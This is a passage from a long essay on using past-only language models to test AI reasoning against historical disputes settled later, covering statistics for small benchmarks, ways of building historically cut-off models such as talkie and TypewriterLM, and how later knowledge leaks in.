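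In a later and simpler version of his argument, physicists measure each particle in one of two ways and always get +1 or −1. Suppose one particle carries the preset results a and a′, the other carries b and b′, and neither measurement affects the other particle. Then

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs can't be greater than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to about 2.83, and experiments agree with it. The algebra was easy enough to do in 1935, but nobody published the argument until 1964. Physicists still disagree about what to conclude from it, so the tester can ask whether such a theory is possible but not which picture of reality is true.

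Other rows have weaknesses that the dates don't show. Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the usual axioms can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it. Cantor's own question therefore has no settled answer to grade against, so the test item has to ask whether the axioms can decide it. That wording hints at the answer by raising the possibility that they might not.

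Kenneth Arrow's theorem nearly fails the condition that someone asked the question before the cutoff. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Arrow made this puzzle an exact question by stating his conditions, such as that the group must rank A above B if everyone does and that no single voter may dictate the result. A prompt that listed the conditions would therefore give the model much of Arrow's contribution.

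Immanuel Kant thought people know the truths of Euclid's geometry without observation, because space is the form in which they perceive objects. Einstein's general relativity, and the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919, count against Euclid's geometry as a description of physical space. Whether they also count against Kant is disputed, because a defender can answer that he was describing how objects must appear to people. It is therefore safer to ask an AI whether physical space is Euclidean than whether Kant was right.

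The question about atoms has a similar gap. Jean Perrin's measurements of tiny grains jiggling in water convinced most of the remaining skeptics in physics and chemistry. But some of them had objected to believing in anything that nobody could observe, and philosophers still disagree about that objection. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers reports, 75% of philosophers favored scientific realism and 12% opposed it. That is strong support, but well below the share of physicists who would say that atoms exist.

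### Why the doubter usually wins

The answer turned out to be "no" for Molyneux's problem, Hilbert's program and vitalism. A model that always sided with the doubter would get all three right, and nine of the twelve questions in the whole table, without reading any of the arguments.

Choosing different famous cases would probably not help much. Chalmers informally surveyed philosophers online about which arguments nearly everyone accepts, and the great majority of the suggestions were arguments against a specific view. One reason is that a single counterexample can refute a general claim, but establishing one takes much more. Stoljar adds that many philosophical problems consist of statements that each look true but can't all be true together, so any solution has to reject at least one of them.

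Rewording the questions fixes only part of this. If half the items are worded "Will every attempt to do this fail?" instead of "Can anyone do this?", a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" will get about half of them right. But a model that always predicts that bold projects will fail will still do well, because its answer will change with the wording. Only items on which the doubter was wrong can reveal this bias. The table has three such items. Comte doubted that anyone could learn what stars are made of, Ernst Mach doubted that atoms exist, and Berkeley ridiculed infinitely small quantities, which Abraham Robinson later put on a consistent footing.

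A tester can add more by pairing a "no" with a closely related "yes":

- No mechanical procedure can decide every question of basic logic, but Alfred Tarski found one for elementary geometry, which he published in full in 1948.
- Arrow's conditions are impossible to meet in general, but Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works when voters' preferences line up along a single scale, such as left to right.
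- Local theories with preset properties can't match quantum mechanics, but David Bohm published a nonlocal one in 1952 that does. John von Neumann had offered a supposed proof in 1932 that no theory of hidden properties could.

A model that doubts every claim gets only one question in each pair right. To get both right, it has to distinguish the two cases by the difference that matters, which is much closer to the skill the tester wants to measure. The model's training cutoff must come before both results, and the tester should ask the two questions in separate conversations.

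If the tester can't build a balanced set, they can at least report how the always-"no" rule scores on the same items. A model that answers nine of the table's twelve questions correctly beats the six expected from coin flips but only matches that rule.

### What a dozen answers can show

Suppose that a tester has managed to balance the set, and that a model gets nine of twelve right. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 43% to 95%, so the result is compatible with a model that is slightly worse than a coin and with one that is almost always right. Someone flipping a coin would get nine or more right about 7% of the time:

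(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.073.

The terms in the numerator are the numbers of ways to get exactly nine, ten, eleven and twelve right, and the denominator, 4,096, is the number of possible outcomes of twelve coin flips.

The usual textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here it gives 50.5% to 99.5%, which seems to rule out guessing. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula on small tests. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that its intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model got all twelve right, the formula would give an interval of zero width, whereas the exact method's interval would extend down to 74%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the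 exact method's intervals wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval. For nine out of twelve, this gives about 47% to 91%, which still includes 50%.

All of these figures hold only if the items are independent, and they are not. Shulman says of forecasting in general that "we have only one history". A developer who trains a model on whether there was a recession in 2008 also changes its answers about unemployment that year. Macroeconomists would learn far more, Shulman says, if they could look at billions of planets with different economies. By contrast, he says, questions about the lives of millions of separate people are largely independent and could supply a great deal of data.

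Philosophy has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Six of the twelve rows rest on proofs that something is impossible, and three of those six concern the limits of formal systems. A model will tend to get all three right or all three wrong, depending on whether its answers generally favor such limits or Hilbert's optimism about formal systems.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If the results on any two items have a correlation of r, then n items carry as much information as

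n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Nobody has measured r for settled philosophical questions, but 0.2 is a modest guess. Twelve items would then be worth 12 / 3.2, or about four. For comparison, three right out of four independent items gives an exact interval from 19% to 99%.

Adding more items of the same kind hardly helps. If the correlation between items (r) is 0.2, a hundred items provide as much information as 4.8 independent ones, and no number of items can provide more than five would. A tester needs about two dozen independent items for an 80% chance of showing that a method with a true accuracy of 75% does better than a coin flip.

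### Choosing the best of many methods

The numbers get worse if the test is a contest, as in the version of Shulman's plan that Bentham's Bulldog describes. Suppose developers compare twenty sets of reasoning rules on the twelve historical items, and that all twenty are useless. Any one of them has a 1.9% chance of getting ten or more right. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0193)²⁰ ≈ 0.32.

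So about a third of the time, the developers would find a method with no merit that got at least ten of twelve right. If the threshold were nine, this would happen 78% of the time.

This calculation treats the twenty methods as independent guesses, but methods that run on the same model will often give the same answers, which lowers the chance that one of them succeeds by luck. Methods that run on different models may also give similar answers. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views Do AIs Take* reports that David Freeborn gave a range of models a survey designed for professional philosophers and found that they often agreed with one another on questions that divided the philosophers. Because of this overlap, a tester who runs twelve items on ten models has far fewer than 120 independent results.

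A different risk arises when the answers to many questions lean the same way. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who answers every question about the coming year as if one party were certain to win the next election. This forecaster does very badly half the time but is more likely to top the rankings than one who gives honest probabilities. Rules of reasoning can amount to the same kind of bet, even if nobody intends it. If one of the twenty instructs the model to distrust ambitious claims, it will do well on a list where most such claims turned out false for that reason alone, and the developers will wrongly conclude that they have found good epistemology.

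### Where more items could come from

Splitting each case into sub-questions, as with vitalism, is the easiest way to lengthen the list. But answers about the same case tend to stand or fall together. Suppose that a tester splits each of the twelve cases into four questions, and that results correlate at 0.5 within a case and 0.2 between cases. The 48 answers are then worth

48 / (1 + 3 × 0.5 + 44 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2

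independent ones, compared with 3.75 before the split. Sub-questions are still useful because they show where a model's reasoning goes wrong. They just don't add much evidence about whether it reasons well in general.

They can also give answers away. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of one set of forecasting questions, which other researchers had generated from later news reports, were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions correctly by using such patterns. Anyone who writes sub-questions about yeast after reading Buchner can easily make the same mistake.

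Minor disputes are more promising, because a tester can draw them from different fields and centuries. Many eighteenth-century scholars dismissed reports that stones fall from the sky. Jean-Baptiste Biot confirmed that they do when he investigated a shower of stones in Normandy in 1803. Mathematicians long assumed that a continuous curve must have a definite direction at most of its points, but in 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented one that has no definite direction at any point. The doubters lost both disputes, so these items would also help to balance the set. Sixty items with a correlation of 0.02 between them would provide about as much information as 27 independent ones, which is enough to distinguish a fairly good method from random guessing.

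However, these questions are less philosophical. Whether stones fall from the sky is a question about how much to trust witnesses, which philosophers care about, but it is far removed from asking what people owe one another. Minor disputes are also less well documented, so it can be hard to establish that able people really disagreed or when they stopped.

Some questions could come from moral disputes. Shulman points out that people have often supported moral positions with factual claims, many of which turned out to be false. Opponents of admitting women to a profession, for example, argued that women did not want to enter it. A model with a training cutoff before the reform could estimate how many women would join within twenty years. Its estimate would help show whether it could recognize that a convenient factual claim was false even though many respectable people believed it. That is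 part of good moral reasoning, but the test would not show whether the model could recognize an injustice.

A looser standard of settlement would add items too. Most philosophers accept Edmund Gettier's 1963 argument that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't seem to know it. Examples like this, which nearly everyone judges the same way, settled the question without an experiment or theorem. Including such cases would make the list more philosophical, but most of them are refutations, so the always-"no" rule would do even better. The answer key would also rest on philosophers' shared intuitions, although the test was supposed to provide an outside check.

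A tester who picks disputes from histories of science and philosophy will pick the memorable ones, where the outcome surprised people. Such a set rewards a model for contradicting the experts. The tester could avoid this by starting from a list of open questions published at the time and including every one that has since been settled. This works for mathematics. When Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that Hilbert listed in 1900 and had partly solved seven more. For philosophy, Chalmers uses the problems in Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. None of them has led to universal agreement, so the same rule would give the tester no items.

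With so few items, it makes sense to save them for a final test. Developers can compare their twenty sets of rules on mathematics, forecasting and other areas where questions are plentiful, then try only the winner on the historical disputes. Shulman's own plan has roughly this order. If the winner is no better than guessing on such disputes, it has a 1.9% chance of getting ten or more out of twelve independent, balanced items right, compared with a 32% chance that at least one of twenty such sets of rules would do so in the contest. Developers can run this test only once on a given group of disputes, because if the first candidate fails and they try a second, they are again using the disputes to choose between candidates.

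## How models that know only the past are built

A well-chosen question is useless as a test if the model already knows the answer. Researchers have tried telling a modern model to pretend it knows only the past, retraining it on old prose, removing knowledge from it, and training a new model on old text alone. A tester can also ask a current model about a question settled after its training text ends. Only these last two methods can keep the answer out of the training text. Neither works well yet, because the historical models built so far reason poorly and philosophical disputes are rarely settled.

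### Telling a modern model to pretend

Instructing a model to ignore everything after a given date works fairly well when a question asks directly for a later fact, but poorly when a later event only affects the answer. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports tests of such instructions on GPT-4o and two other large models. The models changed their answers as instructed on about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who the American president is, and about 70% of the time with words that had gained new meanings, such as "TikTok". They did so only 19.2% of the time when the answer depended on a later event that the question didn't mention. For example, a model answering as of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. If it says 2021, it has used information about the pandemic that delayed them.

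Hilbert's question is indirect in this way. The tester never mentions Gödel, but a modern model's answer will depend on what it learned about him.

Better instructions reduce the problem. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models begin by stating their pretended cutoff and recalling a relevant fact with its year. GPT-4o's share of correct answers to indirect questions rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. Even the best model answered only 71.2% correctly. The plain instruction did far better here than in the 2025 experiment, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

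Asking a model to reason can lower its score, which is a problem for a test of reasoning. When Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its score on indirect questions fell to 25.1%. They suspect that the model recalled later facts while it was thinking. In the 2025 experiment, however, models designed to reason at length did much better on such questions than ordinary ones. These models may just be better at working out what someone in 2018 would have said. The tester wants to know what a model would conclude without the later facts, and even a convincing reconstruction of past opinion doesn't show that.

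Later knowledge also affects a model's vocabulary and assumptions. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They told it the year and gave it one or twenty examples. A second model they trained to date prose mostly placed the continuations in the twenty-first century, and the twenty examples didn't help. In a separate test with questions, up to 20% of the answers revealed later knowledge, for example by remarking that something was not yet known in 1914.

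### Retraining on period text

Fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model on chosen examples, corrects the style much better. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-4o on about 2,000 passages from the same years, after which the dating model could hardly distinguish its prose from real writing of the period.

They also tried a harder test, using 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently. In one, a writer in 1913 imagined a colorful sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers fine-tuned the model on questions with these passages as answers, which cost $29.50, and always held back the passages they would test it on. Expert readers then saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a period source. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned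 model's answer 30% of the time. Readers who couldn't tell the two apart would have chosen each about equally often.

Fine-tuning a modern model on period examples does not remove what it learned before. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a historical model of classical Chinese, therefore says that a fine-tuned modern model has no real cutoff. Such a model might reject Hilbert's program in perfect 1920s prose but still draw its answer from a 1990 textbook.

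It is also possible to train a model to respect dates. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, required a model to list its evidence with a date for each item. A checking program counted the number n of items from after the cutoff. For every question the model wrote several answers, and if any of them included late evidence, each answer earned a reward of

e^(−0.5n),

which is 1 for an answer with no late items, 0.61 for one late item and 0.37 for two. Accuracy counted only when all the answers were free of late evidence. On forecasts of stock rankings, athletes' pay and court rulings, leakage fell from between 2% and 13% to between 0.6% and 3.7%.

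However, the checker can inspect only the evidence the model writes down. A model could cite nothing later than Brouwer's 1928 lecture and still answer "no" because it had learned about Gödel.

### Removing the answer

Unlearning is the attempt to delete knowledge from a trained model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes using it for a test much like retrodiction. The tester makes a model forget a result and anything that would reveal it, asks the model to derive the result again from basic axioms, and checks the attempt with a proof checker.

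In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with 20 classic algorithms. They trained three small modern models to stop revealing each algorithm, then set programming problems that required it. Without hints, the three models together recovered only 11 of the 20. Gemma-4-12B reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes in 88% of attempts but never found Strassen's shortcut for multiplying matrices. With step-by-step hints, it got Strassen's method to work in 88% of attempts, so it could still program the solution and had lacked only the idea.

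A failure in this experiment is more informative than a success. On test questions about the removed algorithm, the models still revealed some knowledge of it 4% to 10% of the time on average, so an apparent reinvention may be partly memory. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models also tend to recover forgotten content after further training on harmless text that doesn't contain it, a problem that wouldn't arise in a model that never had the content.

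Removing all knowledge from after a given date from a model is much harder than removing one algorithm. Nobody can list all the facts that depend on events after 1930, and Zhang and Stadie add that a model can reconstruct a deleted fact from related ones it still has. For Gödel's theorem, the related material would include most of computer science.

*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) describes an approach that takes less compute. One small model is trained on text that the large model should forget and another on text that it should keep, and the two adjust the large model's probabilities for each token it generates. The large model's parameters don't change, so it still contains the later knowledge.

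### Questions settled after the cutoff

A current model can't have memorized an answer that nobody had when its training text stopped. Zhang and Stadie used such questions as a control, including 90 court cases decided after February 2026, when the training text of both their models had already ended. Only this approach lets a tester put questions to a first-rate model that can't have seen the answers. The tester has to switch off web search. The tester also has to leave some months between the reported cutoff and the date the answer became known, because a model's real cutoff can differ from the one its developer reports.

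Suitable philosophical questions are hard to find. All the dated entries in the list of twelve candidate questions were settled by 2015, and any new question would become unusable once developers trained their next models on text discussing it.

### Collecting and dating old text

For older disputes, the remaining option is to train a model from scratch. Levine and colleagues call their 1930 model talkie. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text with a 1913 cutoff. Both teams had to start with texts on paper.

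For talkie, Levine and colleagues gathered English-language books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on works up to then. They chose English so they could check the sources themselves, but they now give high priority to adding other languages, of which German would matter most for the Hilbert question.

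TypewriterLM's training text dates from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's library, with small additions such as parliamentary debates, trial records and Royal Society papers. Most of it dates from 1800 to 1900, so a 1913 cutoff doesn't give the model the outlook of someone living in 1913. The model probably learned far more from descriptions of fermentation as a process of life than from accounts of Buchner's yeast juice.

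Each document then needs a reliable date. Library catalogs contain mistakes, and an old book may have a modern introduction. To filter out suspect documents, Levine and colleagues wrote a program that looks for short runs of words typical of later periods. Luo and colleagues removed traces of later handling, such as library stamps, donor notes and web addresses. Both teams missed some later material, and talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936.

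Underwood and colleagues trained a small historical model for the equivalent of $1,440. They called training from scratch the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism, which is true only if every document is dated correctly. But a tester can search for misdated documents and remove them before training again, whereas a modern model was trained on the whole later record.

### Scanning and cleaning

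Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software has to turn photographs of pages into text. The usual programs make many mistakes on old print. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, a sentence came out full of stray carets and broken words.

Levine and colleagues measured how much scanning errors hurt performance by training models on scanned and human-typed versions of the same texts. With the same amount of computing, models trained on the scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on the typed versions, averaged over 63 tests. Simple rules that repair common errors raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software based on language models is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text. The team is therefore building its own scanning software for historical documents.

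Scanning errors probably damage formal logic more than ordinary prose. A reader can guess a garbled word from its neighbors, but one wrong sign can change a formula without leaving any clue. Cleaning the text may do further damage. Luo and colleagues rejoined words that the scanner had split, and they discarded fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols. The second step removes a lot of junk, but it might also remove the many pages of symbols in *Principia Mathematica*. Anyone who wants to test a model on Hilbert's program should check that the training text still contains the logic.

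### Training and post-training

The main training is much like a modern model's, except that the text is limited. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on about 2.6 passes through its text, for a total of roughly 140 billion tokens. They also built its list of tokens from the old text, so its vocabulary didn't come from a later period either.

A model pretrained only on old text can continue a passage but isn't much good at answering questions. Developers normally fix this in post-training by showing the model many examples of good answers, but people today or modern models write those examples, so the model also learns modern ideas from them.

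Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on period books whose regular structure made them easy to turn into questions and answers, such as encyclopedias, cookbooks, and etiquette and letter-writing manuals. Next, talkie answered varied new requests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the researchers trained talkie to favor those Claude judged better. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations it had held with another Claude model. The researchers admit that using a modern judge influences the model. After this training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those in web articles.

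Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an answer to contain only words from a particular passage in a pre-1913 source, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". A program rejected anything else. They collected 1,000 such answers, had Claude write a fitting question for each, and checked the pairs by hand. They then trained TypewriterLM to write questions itself and produced 287,860 more pairs.

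This rule keeps a word like "incompleteness" out of an answer unless the source uses it. Some modern influence remains, because a modern model still selected which pairs were good enough to keep. The strictness may also have made the answers worse. A judge model rated TypewriterLM's answers better in at most 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a historical model less than half the size that was trained on freely written modern answers.

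### A series of cutoffs

A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens. With a series like this, a tester can put Hilbert's question to one model whose training text ends before Gödel's 1931 paper and to another whose text continues well past it. The later model shows how a model answers when its training text contained the result. If the earlier model gives the same answer in the same terms, the tester should suspect that later text leaked into its training data.

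*Wieszcz-XIX* also mentions ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Its 2006 version has the right cutoff for a careful test of Molyneux's problem. The drawback of such families is that their models are small, since each cutoff requires a separate model. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest model in the recent yearly families has 4 billion parameters.

### What the finished models can do

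Luo and colleagues compared historical and modern models, before post-training, on standard multiple-choice tests. ARC has an easy and a harder set of grade-school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, harder | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
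| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM scores 27.9% on the harder science questions, which is barely better than guessing, so Luo and colleagues seem generous in seeing signs of real reasoning there. Talkie does better, but its HellaSwag score is only about the same as that of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters.

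Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar language. The researchers had Claude rewrite some of the HellaSwag scenes, which test common sense about daily life, in the style and setting of an earlier century. Cookies, for example, became biscuits baked at the hearth. On the rewritten scenes, talkie scored 52.3%, almost level with Qwen3-4B, which fell to 54.0%.

Talkie's modern twin was trained on web pages with the same amount of computing. Talkie scored lower than its twin, but removing questions that made no sense for 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy. This also suggests that training on old text doesn't prevent a model from learning to handle language and numbers. The larger problem is that both models are small by current standards, and it's much easier to find more web pages than more text from before 1931.

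Levine and colleagues also tested whether historical models could write Python, a programming language created decades after their cutoff. The prompt contained a few sample programs, and each model had 100 tries at every problem. The historical models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to a sample. In the best example, the prompt included a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows some grasp of how to undo an operation, which talkie can't have copied from a Python manual, but inventing a way to code proofs as numbers is much harder.

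The models also recall little of their own period. Luo and colleagues asked them about events from before their cutoffs and required the right year and some correct detail. Talkie scored 34.5%, and TypewriterLM scored 6.2% at best. If TypewriterLM gave a poor answer about Driesch's sea urchins, the tester couldn't easily tell whether it had reasoned badly or had never learned about the experiment.

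### Clean or capable

Models free enough of later knowledge for a retrodiction test therefore reason too poorly for a failure to mean much, while those that reason well were trained on data that includes the answers. Making a modern model stronger doesn't help, because models that recall later events better also tend to leak them more, as *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) points out.

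The weakness of historical models is a particular problem for comparing methods of reasoning, because some methods, such as making the best case against one's first answer, require a model to keep track of a long argument. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had volunteers talk with talkie in sessions built around short, structured tasks, partly because talkie is worse than leading models at staying coherent in long conversations. A good method could therefore fail on talkie only because the model loses track of the argument.

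The benchmark *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) shows both sides of the dilemma. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask for a missing sentence, others for facts, and others for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced.

When the researchers measured which of several given answers each model rated most probable, talkie did best. On missing words and sentences, it gave the authentic answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. When the models had to write their own answers, the order reversed. The chat version of talkie scored 32.9 out of 100 for writing passages and 22.6 for knowledge and inference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and 96.1, and GPT-5.6 had the best score for passages, 71.7. Some of talkie's deficit comes from trouble with complicated instructions, but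 that would also hurt it in a retrodiction test.

Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on their own anachronisms, rather than from models trained without information about later events. That may well be right for a chatbot that helps students imagine 1884, but a retrodiction test needs a model without that information, to rule out memory of the outcome. GPT-6 Astra could probably write a fine defense of Hilbert's program in the style of 1928, but its training data would still include accounts of the program's failure.

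A tester can partly work around the dilemma by trying the same method of reasoning on both kinds of model. The tester would give Talkie the old philosophical disputes and give a current model recent questions from law or economics that were settled after its cutoff. If the method improved both sets of answers, leakage would be unlikely to explain the current model's improvement, and Talkie's improvement would show that the benefit wasn't limited to law and economics. The method might still fail when a strong model uses it on philosophy, because neither test covers that combination.

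A stronger historical model would be better, but talkie's planned successor doesn't seem to have appeared. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. In late June, talkie's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still listed only versions with 13 billion parameters, and in September Yakura and colleagues described talkie as one of the largest historical models. Talkie's makers estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much better than talkie, but still years behind the models whose advice people would want to check.

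## How the answer gets in: contamination

When Levine and colleagues asked talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, about the American president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and three of his laws, including the Agricultural Adjustment Act. It dated two of the laws to 1935, although Congress passed all three in 1933. Nobody could have worked out those names from older text, so some later documents must have got into the training data. Talkie can also give a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

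Contamination is any route by which the later answer reaches the model, the prompt or the scoring. Leakage is contamination through the training data. If information about the New Deal got into the training data, Gödel's theorem could have got in too.

### Old books with new text in them

Many leaks start with a wrong date. Harvard's catalog gives each journal or series a single date, which may be the year it began, so a volume printed decades later can pass a 1913 filter. TypewriterLM's output included the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Output from an earlier version of the model included a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

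Philosophy journals pose the same risk. *Mind* began in 1876, and in 1950 it published Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think, which discusses Gödel's theorem. If a library filed every volume under 1876, a model with a 1900 cutoff could learn about the theorem from Turing's paper.

Catalog dates can fail to identify modern editions. Szymon Kocur, who built the collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 described in *Wieszcz-XIX*, checked 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans of modern editions from a lending collection, and the date field had not shown that any of them were modern.

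Even a correctly dated work may come in a later edition. A 1960s reprint of Driesch's lectures might open with a preface in which the editor calls vitalism discredited, and a modern edition of Locke might have a footnote on how newly sighted patients did. If the catalog gives only the original date, these additions enter the training text with the old book. Translations cause a similar problem. Kocur found after training that his collection still contained 79 translations recent enough to be in copyright, and 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. The library that supplied them classified works by literary period rather than by date of translation. A 1967 English translation of a Hilbert lecture, filed under the 1920s, could include an introduction explaining why his program failed.

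Newer scanning software fills in likely words where a page is hard to read, so it can add a modern fact even to a correctly dated text with no later additions. Suppose a 1928 article says that a finite proof of the consistency of arithmetic is "in sight", but a stain covers the last two words. Software trained on modern text might supply "impossible". A tester could catch this only by comparing the scanned text with an image of the page.

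### Modern judges, prompts and graders

Post-training can push a model toward the later answer without teaching it any later fact. Suppose talkie writes two equally good replies about Hilbert's program, one hopeful and one doubtful. A modern judge model trained on accounts of Gödel's work may rate the doubtful one higher. If this happens often enough, training on the judge's ratings will make talkie's replies more skeptical of formal systems in general, and that shift alone may lead it to answer "no" to Hilbert's question.

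Post-training also makes the cutoffs of current models less certain. Paleka and colleagues point out that a developer's stated cutoff may cover only the first stage of training, while the human ratings used afterward can add newer information. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They admit that it might have guessed the date from earlier reports.

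The prompt's grammar can reveal the outcome. The past tense in "Why did vitalists think that chemistry could not explain life?" implies that nobody thinks so any more. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* reports that models leak less later knowledge when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that it is that date. "Use nothing published after 1890" is therefore a better instruction than "Assume that it is 1890", though neither removes what the model has learned about Buchner's later experiment.

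Some testers will also want to let the model search for documents, for example to find out whether this improves its reasoning. Forecasting researchers often use a similar setup called backtesting, in which they ask a model about events whose outcomes are already known and try to limit it to earlier information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for 393 such questions with Google's date filter set to exclude later pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. Some were old pages that had since been updated, and others had recent headlines in a sidebar. One article listed conflicts between the United States and Iran up to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that there had not been one. Similarly,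 a misdated physiology handbook with no entry for the life force would reveal that vitalism had been rejected.

Researchers have had some success filtering out these leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with a date filter, a model that screens the results, date limits on other tools, and a block on websites that would report the outcome. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' explanations into single claims, dated each claim and estimated how much it influenced the forecast. For one model, Qwen3.5-35B, later information accounted for 5.2% of the influence without search and 13.1% with date-filtered search. When a further step checked every claim and discarded the late ones, the figure fell to 1.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points.

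But a filter can't correct the order of the results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no such meaning until 2021. A modern search engine might likewise put Brouwer's 1928 lecture at the top of a search on Hilbert, because later historians connect it with Gödel. Searching a fixed collection of old texts with a program that only matches words would be safer.

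Testers who know the outcome can give it away through their choice of questions. In 1890, chemists could not reproduce many biological processes outside living things. A tester who asks only about fermentation has picked the one that Buchner would soon reproduce, which hints at the answer. Choosing Comte's claim about the stars gives a similar hint.

Graders can make a similar mistake when they score the answers. Suppose a model with a 1910 cutoff writes that the parts of an embryo "influence one another". A grader who knows about chemical signals between cells may read this as predicting those signals, although Driesch had already proposed in 1894 that each reaction in the embryo triggers others.

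### Measuring surprise and recall

Researchers have two main ways to check whether a historical model was exposed to later facts. They can measure the probability the model assigns to a description of a later event, or they can ask it about the event directly.

The usual measure of surprise is bits per byte, where a byte is the computer storage for one plain letter or space:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / number of bytes.

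Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the text, in order. For example, "yeast juice ferments sugar" is 26 bytes long. If each word is one token and the model gives the words probabilities of 1/256, 1/1,024, 1/64 and 1/4, they take 8, 10, 6 and 2 bits. The total is 26 bits, or 1 bit per byte. A model whose training text described Buchner's work might give "juice" a probability of 1/16 and "ferments" 1/8. The total would then fall to 17 bits, or 0.65 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes lets researchers compare models that split text into tokens differently.

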